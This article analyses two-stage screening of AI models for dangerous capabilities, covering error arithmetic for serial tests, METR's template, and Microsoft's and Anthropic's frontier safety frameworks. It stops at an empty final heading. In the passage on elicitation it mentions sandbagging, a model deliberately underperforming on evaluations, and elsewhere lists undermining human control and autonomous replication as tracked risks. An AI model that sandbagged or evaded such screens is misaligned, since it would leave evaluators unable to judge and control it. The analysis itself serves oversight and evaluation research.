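# Two-stage screening of AI models: using general research ability to decide when to test for specific dangers

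## What a two-stage screen is and how errors combine across its stages

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, usually before release and sometimes during training. Most of these tests target a specific field in which a model could do severe harm, such as biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Evaluators ask specialists where an attacker would need help, then check whether the model can give it. These tests work only for dangers that somebody has already described. A model that is good at research in general might help create a weapon that nobody has described, and there is no direct test for that.

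One way around the difficulty is a two-stage screen, in which a first test that takes little effort to run decides which models receive a second, more laborious assessment. The first test can be a broad research proxy, which is a general measure of research ability used in place of a direct test for a specific danger. Examples include a science benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) and a model's performance at AI research. Some frameworks instead use training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making the model, or effective compute, which adjusts that amount for better algorithms to give a single scale of progress. The first-stage result that starts the second stage is called the trigger. A model that meets the trigger is a flagged model, and the second stage is its follow-up assessment.

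The case for using a proxy is that skill in mathematics, science and general problem-solving tends to correlate with performance in specialised fields. For this reason, developers typically do not run the deeper assessment on models that stay well below the leading ones on broad measures, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

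The correlation between general ability and dangerous abilities is imperfect. A model trained mainly on biological sequences may reason poorly in general and still be very good at one dangerous task, and a new ability to assist with laboratory work may matter even in a model with mediocre scores. The Forum allows for exceptions in both cases, but someone has to notice that a model is an exception. Benchmarks also become saturated over time, meaning that the leading models all score near the top. A saturated benchmark no longer separates these models, and a trigger that depends on it flags every new model.

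### What the trigger starts

The follow-up assessment can be domain testing, expert consultation or monitoring. A domain is a field of possible harm that evaluators can test separately, such as biology, cyber operations or cryptography. Domain tests range from question sets, which a computer can mark, to uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. In one design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, biology novices attempt technical tasks relevant to engineering a pathogen, some with the model and others with only ordinary online resources.

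Expert consultation is useful when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, and no existing score shows whether the ability matters. Specialists then judge which obstacles the ability might remove for an attacker. This is called expert elicitation when it follows a structured procedure for collecting and combining their judgements. The similar term capability elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training.

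Monitoring means watching a model over time, during training or after release, for signs of what it can do and how people use it. It needs the least foresight. A domain test requires someone to have already named the domain, and a panel of experts can propose one, but monitoring may reveal a use that nobody had thought of. By then, however, people may already be using the model that way.

### Assessment and restriction

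A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A trigger only commits the developer to further evaluation. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blanks policy from a group that evaluates AI models, distinguishes the two, although it confusingly calls its trigger a "General Capability Threshold". A developer that adopts the template chooses a score on each of several benchmarks, in areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and checks that its best model falls short of every one. It does the same with a few cheap tests more closely related to the dangers, such as questions about laboratory protocols, and confirms that the model was not specially trained on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions is not met, the developer begins a fuller evaluation.

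Restrictions apply only at the "Hazardous Capability Thresholds". Before a developer builds a model that could give serious help with a chemical or biological weapon, it must be able to stop most criminal groups from stealing the model. Before it releases one, it needs refusals and filters that hold up against malicious users. A developer that cannot provide these safeguards must halt.

The trigger in METR's template does shift the burden of proof, though. Once a model meets it, the developer must produce reasonably strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous abilities, and if it can't, it must act as if the model has them. The developer also has four weeks from the start of the evaluation to confirm that its security matches the model's capabilities. If it misses that deadline, it must stop further frontier development until it can confirm this.

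Separating the two stages lets a developer set a low threshold for further testing. If a benchmark score alone could block a release, every false alarm would hold back a product unnecessarily, and commercial pressure would push developers to raise the threshold. With two stages, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary assessment. METR accordingly recommends cautious threshold scores, though it concedes that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". The Frontier Model Forum argues for erring towards caution because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

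### Where the idea comes from

Doctors have used the same arrangement, called triage, for decades. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, define a triage test as one that comes before an existing test and determines which patients go on to it. Their example is the Ottawa ankle rules, a simple decision aid for suspected fractures. Patients who test negative do not need an X-ray. A triage test may be less accurate than the test it precedes. It is meant to spare patients a test that is expensive, invasive or slow, and Bossuyt and colleagues state that it does not aim to make the diagnosis more accurate.

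Psychologists came to the question through the selection of recruits, students and employees. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser published *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* in 1957, and *Integration*, a book chapter on psychological measurement, credits them with the principle that a test's value depends on its purpose. Psychologists also associate them with the bandwidth-fidelity dilemma, which is that an examiner with limited testing time can learn a little about many traits or a lot about a few. Ones and Viswesvaran (1996), in *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, favored breadth for hiring. That conclusion may not carry over to predicting whether a model can help with a particular weapon, which is a much narrower question than how well someone will do a job.

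Testing in sequence eases the dilemma, because a broad, low-precision test can come first, followed by a narrow, precise one only for those who need it. Barone, Boldt and Rock (1968), in *A Two Stage Decision Approach to the Selection Problem*, worked out cutoff scores that sort candidates at the first stage into accepted, rejected and undecided, with only the undecided taking a second test. In a screen for AI models, the first stage either clears a model or leaves it undecided, with no outright rejection. The narrow test can therefore clear a harmless model that the broad test sent forward by mistake, but it can't catch a dangerous model that the broad test cleared, because that model never takes the second test.

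Screening in stages reduces testing but also gathers less information. Personnel researchers distinguish such "multiple-hurdle" systems from "compensatory" ones, in which everybody takes every test and a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Iowa State University's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* explains that the compensatory design often selects better people, while the multiple-hurdle design saves money because only people who pass the earlier stages take the expensive ones.

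### Two tests in series

Two numbers describe a test's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous models that the test reports as positive. Specificity is the share of harmless models that it reports as negative. In a two-stage screen a model ends up with a positive result only if both tests come out positive, which gives the formulas in Ausvet's *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, an online calculator for epidemiologists:

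Overall sensitivity = Se1 × Se2

Overall specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2)

Here Se1 and Sp1 are the sensitivity and specificity of the first test, and Se2 and Sp2 are those of the follow-up. The screen catches a dangerous model only if both tests flag it, so the sensitivities multiply and the combined sensitivity is lower than either. A harmless model causes a false alarm only if both tests wrongly flag it, so the false-alarm rates multiply and specificity rises. Both formulas assume that the tests' errors are independent given the model's true state. This means that among dangerous models, a miss by one test doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and likewise for false alarms among harmless models.

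Suppose evaluators screen 40 models, 2 of which are dangerous. The first test has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and the follow-up has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. These figures are illustrative, and the counts below are averages over many such batches.

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 38 |
| Flagged by the first test | 1.9 | 15.2 |
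| Positive after the follow-up | 1.52 | 1.52 |

About 17 of the 40 models go on to the follow-up. Overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and overall specificity is 1 − 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.96. If the evaluators had given all 40 models the follow-up without the first test, they would have found, on average, 1.6 dangerous models instead of 1.52 and raised 3.8 false alarms instead of 1.52. The first stage therefore avoids more than half of the expensive follow-up tests while missing very few additional dangerous models. Most of the misses happen in the follow-up, even though it looks more rigorous. Half of the final positives are still false alarms, a known problem when screening for anything rare.

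A first test with such lopsided figures is not hard to build. METR's template flags a model that reaches any one of several scores. This amounts to testing in parallel, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, the opposite of a two-stage screen. Two benchmarks that each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80 would have a combined sensitivity of 0.96 and specificity of 0.64, again assuming their errors are independent. Medical planners have looked for similar profiles. *Optimal Triage Test Characteristics to Improve the Cost-Effectiveness of the Xpert MTB/RIF*, a 2013 analysis of tuberculosis testing, considered a five-dollar triage test with 95% sensitivity and 75% specificity, used before a more expensive assay. It concluded that a triage test with high sensitivity and only modest specificity could make the whole programme much more affordable.

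That preference changes if there are not enough evaluators to assess every flagged model. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, studied rapid COVID-19 tests as a filter for scarce laboratory tests. They found that when capacity is limited, triage lets testers reach more people and find more cases, and that the gain is larger when the triage test has high specificity. The same holds for the 40 models. With room for only ten follow-up assessments, evaluators would find an average of 0.4 dangerous models if they chose ten at random from the full batch, and 0.89 if they chose ten at random from the flagged models. If the first test had a specificity of 0.80 instead of 0.60, it would flag an average of only 9.5 models. Evaluators could then assess nearly every flagged model in a typical batch, and would find close to 1.52 dangerous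 ones on average.

### Coverage

All of this assumes that the follow-up looks in the right place. For a screen whose purpose is to catch dangers that nobody has described, this is the weakest assumption of the lot. Coverage is the chance that the follow-up assessment includes the domain in which a model is in fact dangerous, and it enters the formula as a third factor:

Overall sensitivity = Se1 × coverage × Se2

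If evaluators test the right domain only half the time, the sensitivity of the example falls from 0.76 to 0.38. The screen now finds 0.76 of the 2 dangerous models on average and lets the rest through, some of them with a clean report from an expensive assessment. Better tests help little. With a perfect first test the figure would be 0.40, and with two perfect tests it would be 0.50, because no screen can find more than its coverage allows. (A test in the wrong domain might still come out positive by accident, but that would send the developer off to guard against the wrong danger.)

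Evaluators can raise coverage by testing more domains, but this lowers specificity. Suppose that each domain test wrongly flags one harmless model in ten. A follow-up that runs four of these tests and counts any positive as a positive overall would clear only about 66% of the harmless models it receives (0.90⁴). In the example, false alarms would rise from 1.5 to about 5.2. Each added domain also makes the follow-up more expensive, and evaluators still have to choose which four to test.

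Coverage can also fail within a domain. Many domain tests measure a bottleneck, meaning a skill that experts believe an attacker lacks. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that passes as safe because it is bad at thinking up new biological threats, but could help with a weapon in a way the evaluators did not test. It also points out that evaluators usually test models one at a time, while an attacker could combine a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at carrying them out.

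### When both stages make the same mistake

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful too. The same quirks of a model can affect both tests, and the same team often runs both with the same tools. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the effects of correlated errors. When a final positive requires two positives, positively correlated errors raise overall sensitivity and lower overall specificity. If the first test misses only dangerous models that the follow-up would also have missed, sensitivity in the example rises from 0.76 to 0.80, which is the follow-up's own sensitivity and the highest the screen can reach. If the follow-up's false alarms all concern models that the first test also wrongly flags, the first test removes none of them. Specificity then drops from 0.96 to 0.90, and the 3.8 false alarms return.

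A data set analysed by Fanshawe and colleagues shows how large these effects can be. It covers 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Among the 1,299 without cancer, 129 had a false positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have had two false positives, but 63 did. Of the ten patients with cancer, the first test caught nine and the repeat caught eight, all of whom had tested positive the first time. Those eight double positives are slightly better than the 7.2 expected under independence, but ten cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

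Weak capability elicitation is dangerous mainly because it lowers sensitivity at each stage, not because it correlates the stages' errors. Suppose that half of all dangerous models show their abilities readily, and the two tests catch 95% and 80% of them. The other half need better prompting or tools than the evaluators use, and the tests catch only 50% and 20% of these. The screen as a whole catches 76% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 43% overall. An analyst who averaged each test's sensitivity over both groups and multiplied the averages would get 36%, so the correlation makes the true rate slightly higher than the formula predicts. But an evaluator who had tried the tests only on models that show their abilities readily would expect the screen to catch 76%.

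Shared errors do hurt when developers test again for reassurance. If a positive on either of two tests counts, correlated errors reduce how much sensitivity the second test adds. In the bowel-cancer data, Fanshawe and colleagues calculate that a repeat test with independent errors would have raised sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.99. Sensitivity stayed at 0.90 because the repeat missed the same one cancer as the first test. Running a benchmark again with the same poor prompts is likely to help about as little. Errors can also carry over from one model to the next. Both METR and the Frontier Model Forum allow a developer to argue that a new model is safe because it scores below an older one that evaluators have already examined. If the evaluators failed to draw out the older model's abilities, the argument for the new model relies on the same mistake.

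The remedies are meant to improve elicitation. METR asks for the effort that a malicious actor with full access to the model might make, including further training on harmful tasks and systems of several cooperating agents. The Frontier Model Forum describes using versions of models with fewer safety refusals, so that a refusal is not mistaken for an inability. It also treats an unexpectedly low score as a possible reason for more testing, since the cause may be a faulty set-up or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. A screen that clears every low-scoring model cannot detect either problem.

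It is hard to find out how often the first stage misses a dangerous model, because cleared models normally receive no second test. For medical triage, Bossuyt and colleagues recommend giving a group of patients both the triage test and the existing test, then checking the true condition of those who are negative on the first but positive on the second. Evaluators could similarly run the full follow-up on some cleared models. Measuring the miss rate this way would take a large sample, since the 23 cleared models in the example contain on average only 0.1 dangerous models. But a much smaller sample could show whether cleared models sometimes score higher than flagged models on the domain tests. If that happens often, the broad measure is a poor guide to that domain, even if it works well in others.

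## Microsoft's framework: general benchmark scores as the trigger

A benchmark trigger suits companies that do not expect their models to be dangerous yet, because they can put off the more expensive tests until a model reaches a set score. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, reportedly relied on a single score. Under its 2024 policy, if a model solved more than half the problems on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition-style programming tasks, the company would have to set up a full system of tests for dangerous abilities before developing the model much further or releasing it. A coding score was a natural choice for a coding company, but a model could have become very good at biology without its coding score rising.

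METR wrote its template for companies in a similar position, but spread the trigger over many benchmarks. The template lists leading models' scores beside the blank for each threshold. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76.6%. On LiveCodeBench, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 48.8%, just below Magic's threshold. METR's template sets the general thresholds below the state of the art of early 2024. These thresholds stay fixed as the field advances, so a company that keeps improving its models will eventually cross them.

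The template also has company staff estimate how much training compute would take a model past the threshold and share the forecast with the chief executive and an outside auditor. After the first model is flagged, benchmark scores matter less. The company then repeats the full evaluation at least every six months, and also for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated.

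Microsoft adopted a benchmark trigger for its most advanced models. It published its framework in February 2025, following voluntary commitments that it and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024, and revised the framework a year later.

### Six abilities and the 70% rule

In the February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the first stage is called the leading indicator assessment. It consists of benchmarks in six areas:

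- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- long-context reasoning, which means working with very long inputs
- spatial understanding and awareness
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft regards these as precursors of five dangerous abilities, which it calls tracked high-risk capabilities. A model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carry out a destructive cyberattack. It might also undermine human control, manipulate people on a large scale, or complete expert-level work, including AI research, on its own.

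Microsoft does not explain which area is a precursor of which danger. Some pairings are easy to guess, such as software engineering and cyberattacks, but manipulation has no obvious match. Microsoft added manipulation and loss of control to its list of dangers in 2026 but kept the same six areas as in the original *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which tracked only weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. A model that is unusually persuasive but has ordinary scores in mathematics and programming would probably not get past the first stage.

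Microsoft sets three conditions for including a benchmark but does not name the ones it uses. The best models should typically score below 70% on the benchmark. It must measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than skill in an application like predicting financial markets. It also needs enough prompts to account for variation in a model's answers to the same question.

The 70% figure is a condition on the benchmark, so a model does not meet the trigger just by scoring 71%. The condition leaves room for a better model to score measurably higher. If the best existing model scores 60%, a new model that makes half as many mistakes will score 80%. The same improvement on a score of 94% adds only three points, which random variation can hide. Having enough prompts keeps that variation small. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, its score will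 vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about seven points on a 50-question benchmark and about 1.5 points on a 1,000-question one.

A benchmark can be saturated by this standard even if the models tested on it aren't dangerous, and models can be dangerous before it is saturated. On ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, METR lists a score of 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 79% for human experts. Microsoft's rule would count against that benchmark even though the model scored below the experts. On BioLP-Bench, which also tests knowledge of laboratory protocols, the average expert scores only 38.4%, so a model could far outscore the experts and still fall well short of a perfect score.

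Replacing a saturated benchmark also takes extra work, because the new one has no past scores to compare against. Someone has to run older and rival models on it before Microsoft can tell whether a model has moved past the frontier. The word "typically" leaves open how long a benchmark may stay in use once the leading models pass 70%.

### Which models take the benchmarks, and when

The assessment applies to models covered by the frontier-model requirements of laws such as the EU AI Act and its counterparts in California and New York, which rely mainly on training compute. It also applies when Microsoft fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model using more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If another company built the original and Microsoft does not know its training compute, Microsoft uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations.

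In 2025 Microsoft set its own criteria for which models to test. It tested any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, or that it otherwise expected might have them, and any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations. It called the link between compute and performance imperfect and promised to revisit that threshold. The 2026 version of the framework contains neither rule, a change that Microsoft describes as aligning its scope with regulation. A company will find it harder to argue its way out of a legal definition than out of its own expectations. But the 2025 wording covered relatively small models that a team had tuned for frontier performance, and such models may now fall below every legal threshold and never be benchmarked.

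Microsoft runs these benchmarks on a model in scope during pre-training, when the model learns from a large body of text, and again when pre-training ends. It repeats them after post-training, when developers teach the model to reason, use tools and follow instructions, and once more before deployment. In 2025 Microsoft had no separate test after post-training. Adding one makes sense because models now gain so much of their ability at that stage. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model from the company's model-building division, includes graphs of the model's scores in competition mathematics and programming during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. The model began that phase with no exposure to examples of step-by-step AI reasoning, so benchmarks run at the end of pre-training would have been a poor guide to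 the finished model's abilities.

Microsoft repeats the benchmarks on models in scope at least every six months, since further fine-tuning and better tools can make a released model more capable. In 2025 it also promised to repeat the follow-up assessment at least every six months, but it now repeats that assessment only after a material change to the deployed model's risk profile, such as significant fine-tuning or a decision to let customers fine-tune the model themselves. This makes the framework more dependent on the benchmarks. If outsiders find a better way of prompting a model that Microsoft has already assessed, the six-monthly benchmarks may reveal the improvement, but only if Microsoft's staff use the new method when they run them.

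### What counts as "frontier capabilities"

Microsoft carries out a follow-up assessment on "any model demonstrating frontier capabilities", but the 2026 version of its framework does not define this trigger or attach a score to it.

In a 2025 footnote, Microsoft said that a model had frontier capabilities if it made "a significant jump in performance beyond the existing capability frontier" in one of the six areas, or if it went beyond frontier performance in most of them. Suppose the best existing model scores 60% in every area. A new model that scored 80% in science alone would presumably be flagged, and so would one that scored 62% in four areas. Microsoft did not say how large a jump had to be to count as significant, how to combine several benchmarks in one area, or whether "the frontier" meant the best model in the industry or the best at Microsoft.

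If it meant the industry's best, a model that equalled the leader in all six areas would not have met the trigger. That could be reasonable when equally capable models are already on the market, because one more may add little to what an attacker can do. But if the leading model is dangerous and carefully guarded, a company that has caught up would not have checked whether its own model needs the same protection. The problem also grows over time, because a developer that always stayed slightly behind the leaders could go for years without a flagged model while its models became far more capable. METR's fixed scores avoid this, but they eventually flag every new model.

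The definition seems to have disappeared as a side effect of another change. Microsoft had put it in a footnote to its old sentence about scope. When it rewrote that sentence to refer to the law, it removed the footnote but kept the phrase, now undefined, in the trigger. The change log does not mention this. Microsoft's staff may still apply the 2025 meaning, or they may flag any model that comes close to the leaders. For a strong model that trails the leaders, that choice determines whether there is a follow-up. Some flexibility is unavoidable because the benchmarks keep changing, but the staff who interpret the phrase work for the company that will have to pay for the follow-up and perhaps delay a product.

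### The follow-up assessment

For each danger on its list, Microsoft works with outside experts to model who might try to cause it, which technical steps would hold them back and how severe the result would be. Evaluators use these risk models to choose their tests. At the first stage, they also use them to rule out scenarios in which the AI model seems unable to overcome one of the technical obstacles. The first stage therefore affects both whether the follow-up happens and what it examines, so a misleadingly low score could reduce coverage even for a flagged model.

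The evaluators combine systematic measurement with adversarial testing, in which they try to get harmful performance out of the model. They record their assumptions, methods and results, and any doubts about the method's validity. Internal experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outsiders, who may test the model themselves or only review Microsoft's testing.

Microsoft also commits itself to serious capability elicitation at this stage. Evaluators may fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, optimise the prompts, connect it to tools or have several copies work together, and they are supposed to account for the resources a real attacker would have. Microsoft sets no comparable standard for the first-stage benchmarks, so a model that scores badly on them because it was poorly prompted may never reach the second stage. METR, by contrast, wants developers to work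 on elicitation even in early tests if those tests involve agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

Evaluators may also consider factors outside the model, including how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools and freely downloadable models. Microsoft's 2025 framework presented this as a regular part of the assessment, but the 2026 version makes it optional. The model then receives a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each danger, based on the capability thresholds below.

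| Level | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Does not respond, or gives only public information | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as software tasks that take a person under an hour |
| Medium | Gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates the planning of simple attacks, such as phishing, for a low-skilled attacker | Completes tasks worth a few hours of human work but needs help with complex errors |
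| High | Meaningfully helps an expert with a novel threat, or someone with medium skill with a known one | Meaningfully helps an attacker of low to medium skill to cause severe disruption | Completes a range of tasks worth several days of work, or most coding tasks at expert level |
| Critical | Meaningfully helps an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one | Helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or lets well-resourced experts defeat hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |

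Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules for AI products. A model rated high or critical gets further review and safeguards such as refusals, abuse monitoring or release to trusted users only. Evaluators then reassess the model, and Microsoft aims to lower its rating to medium or low before release. Senior executives make the final decision. If Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, it commits to pausing development and deployment until it can.

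The ratings are defined in words, so evaluators have to decide for themselves what counts as meaningful help. The low-risk definition fits badly with the rest of the procedure because it includes models that do not respond to questions about weapons, even though they may only be refusing. Thorough elicitation should keep evaluators from mistaking refusal for low risk, but the definition does not rule out that mistake.

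Loss of control and manipulation are missing from the table because Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for them and is still researching how to test for them before release. For now, Microsoft can rate a flagged model on only three of the five dangers it tracks. It looks for new kinds of danger through horizon scanning and similar work, but the follow-up assessment covers only the dangers it already tracks.

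### Security from the first stage

Microsoft gives every model that must take the leading indicator assessment "robust baseline security protection", whatever its scores and without waiting for any of these ratings. Assessment and restriction are therefore not fully separate, though this restriction limits who inside the company can access the model, not whether customers can use it.

Acting early makes sense because nobody knows during pre-training, when the first benchmarks take place, what the finished model will be able to do. A company also cannot undo the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Microsoft's rule avoids the four-week gap that METR's template allows, if the baseline is high enough.

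How high it is remains unclear. Microsoft gives more detail about its measures for models rated high, which it intends to secure against insiders and most cybercrime groups by encrypting weights, restricting access and simulating attacks. It acknowledges that effective security practices for models rated critical need further work.

### General scores as a temporary solution

Microsoft considers general benchmarks "the most useful leading indicator of high-risk capabilities currently". As evaluation methods mature, it plans to move the first stage towards more direct tests of the dangers on its list. It announced the same plan in 2025, and the six general areas were still in place a year later.

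Convenience probably explains part of the delay. Microsoft has to run the first stage several times on every model in scope, and general benchmarks take much less effort than a realistic test of help with a weapon. Other developers also publish their scores on many of the same benchmarks, so Microsoft can tell where the frontier is without access to rival models. *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), from Microsoft's model-building division, Microsoft AI, compares the model with its competitors using figures from the competitors' own model cards.

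Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), written for a voluntary reporting scheme hosted by the OECD, acknowledges that many widely used benchmarks lose validity over time and translate poorly to real-world settings. It adds that benchmarks are not advancing as fast as AI itself. These are reasons for caution about direct tests for specific dangers as well, since many existing ones are also sets of questions.

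Even when a model gets a remarkable science score, Microsoft follows up only with tests for the dangers on its list. There is therefore little reason to hope that using a broad research proxy here will help with unnamed dangers, and switching to direct tests at the first stage would lose less than it might seem to.

Direct tests would help most with specialised models, whose general scores are weak evidence of their ability in their specialty. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* lists MAI Cyber 1 Flash among the division's models. If it is a small model built for security work, as the name suggests, its results in mathematics or long-context reasoning would be a poor guide to how much it could help an attacker. A developer can use both kinds of test side by side, as in METR's template.

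### MAI-Thinking-1 as a test case

Microsoft announced its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026, releasing it first to selected customers and later as a public preview. According to Microsoft AI, the model scored 97.0% and 94.5% on the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. It scored 87.7% on a recent edition of LiveCodeBench, far above the threshold Magic had reportedly set on an earlier edition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Under the 70% rule, only SWE-Bench Pro could be included in the leading indicator assessment, and only if the best models also typically scored below 70% on it.

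The public documents accompanying the model contain little about the framework. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives no leading indicator results and no risk level for any tracked danger, and refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations. That report has sections on internal safety evaluation and on red teaming (adversarial testing) by Microsoft and by independent testers. Microsoft AI's announcement describes how the developers trained the model to refuse harmful requests without refusing legitimate ones, and compares it on both counts with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The framework rates what a model is able to do, which refusal rates don't measure.

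On this evidence, the model may have been out of scope. It uses 34.7 billion parameters at a time, and its developers trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens (units of text). A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 7 × 10^24 operations. That is just below 10^25, the threshold at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Reinforcement learning would add to the total and could take it past that threshold.

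The model may instead have been run on the benchmarks without being flagged. Microsoft describes it as one of the strongest models of its size and says it matches Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. Matching a leading model would not have been enough to trigger a follow-up assessment under the 2025 definition, though it might have been under a looser reading of "frontier capabilities".

The remaining possibility is that Microsoft did the follow-up and rated the model low or medium. Microsoft promises in the framework to publish a model's risk classification, but neither the model card nor the announcement contains one. Each of the three possibilities would imply something very different about how well the screen works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of company policies published before Microsoft's revision, describes the general problem that, without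 more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether current practices are adequate.

Publishing the first-stage results would take little effort and remove much of the uncertainty. METR's template has developers release their scores on the screening benchmarks with each model. Microsoft often has the opportunity to do this. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced another batch of models in November.

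## Anthropic's policy: from measured progress to AI research as the trigger

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares each new model with its earlier ones. Under its 2025 policy, a large enough improvement triggered a full round of tests for dangerous abilities. The company dropped that rule in 2026 and now watches AI research for signs that models could also transform research in other fields, including weapons development. Both approaches are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that Anthropic first published in 2023 and has since revised eight times.

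### Four times the effective compute

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), evaluators first assessed whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met this trigger if its results on automated tests in risk-relevant domains showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out its abilities had accumulated. If neither condition held, Anthropic required no further testing. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment, but could not use this discretion to reduce testing.

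Evaluators estimate effective compute from the way test scores rise as training compute grows. They work out how much more compute the older model would have needed, on that trend, to match the newer one. Suppose each doubling of training compute has added five points to the score on some test. A new model that scores ten points higher has made two doublings of progress, so its effective compute is four times as large, even if better algorithms account for the whole gain. In general, if a doubling is worth b points, a gain of g points corresponds to an increase by a factor of

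K = 2^(g/b)

Anthropic planned to track this figure during pre-training on a weighted mixture of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. A mixture can hide a jump in one field. Suppose it consists of four equally weighted datasets and evaluators average the number of doublings. If a model has a sixteenfold gain (four doublings) on the biology dataset and no gain on the other three, the average is one doubling, or a factor of 2, and the model does not meet the trigger. Anthropic called the method an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

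The six-month rule dealt with improvements that come after pre-training, such as better prompting and tools. Anthropic had no way to convert these into effective compute, so it counted calendar time, a crude measure but one that has no ceiling and doesn't depend on how well a model is prompted. Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six in 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter one had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of tests under the old rule finished three days late, and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before answering.

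Anthropic compared each new model with its own last fully tested model, so small improvements accumulated. Three successive models that each improved by a factor of 1.6 would together pass the fourfold mark (1.6³ ≈ 4.1). Anthropic therefore could not avoid a follow-up by staying slightly behind the industry's leader, as Microsoft perhaps could.

The follow-up was demanding on paper. Evaluators had to map the most likely and most serious ways of misusing a model, and make a compelling case that they had not missed any other threat with substantial risk. Microsoft's framework has no such requirement for coverage. They also had to test versions of the model without safety training, using the tools and fine-tuning available to a realistic attacker, and forecast how much results might improve before the next round. Ideally they would finish within about a month. If Anthropic could not show that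 the model was well below a capability threshold, it would act as if the model had crossed it.

For biological weapons, Anthropic later used general comparisons in almost the opposite way. According to its February 2026 risk report, it gives enhanced safeguards to any model whose general capabilities, as judged by automated evaluations, match or exceed those of Claude Opus 4. It reserves expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, because it is less clear which safeguards those models need. In one such trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Skipping it saves money without reducing safety as long as the safeguards are adequate for the stronger model, but Anthropic then knows less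 about how much help that model gives. The company acknowledges that it is still very uncertain about the level of risk.

### A checkpoint in software engineering

Version 2.2 had a separate trigger for AI research, for which Anthropic had set two capability thresholds. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Testing for either is laborious, so Anthropic used an easier test to rule both out. It checked whether a model could complete, on its own, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours.

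Once a model reached this checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have stronger security in place or nearly so, publish an update on its progress, and begin testing for the full AI research threshold "and any additional risks". In the 2023 version of the policy, a similar level of autonomous ability automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic concluded that abilities at that level did not justify those safeguards and made them a reason for further testing instead.

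Because it refers to "any additional risks", this checkpoint comes closer than anything in Microsoft's framework to using a broad research proxy to screen for dangers that nobody has named. Anthropic's only example of such a risk was autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. It gave no procedure for identifying others, so coverage would have depended on what the people planning the tests thought of.

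### Saturated tests and a survey of sixteen people

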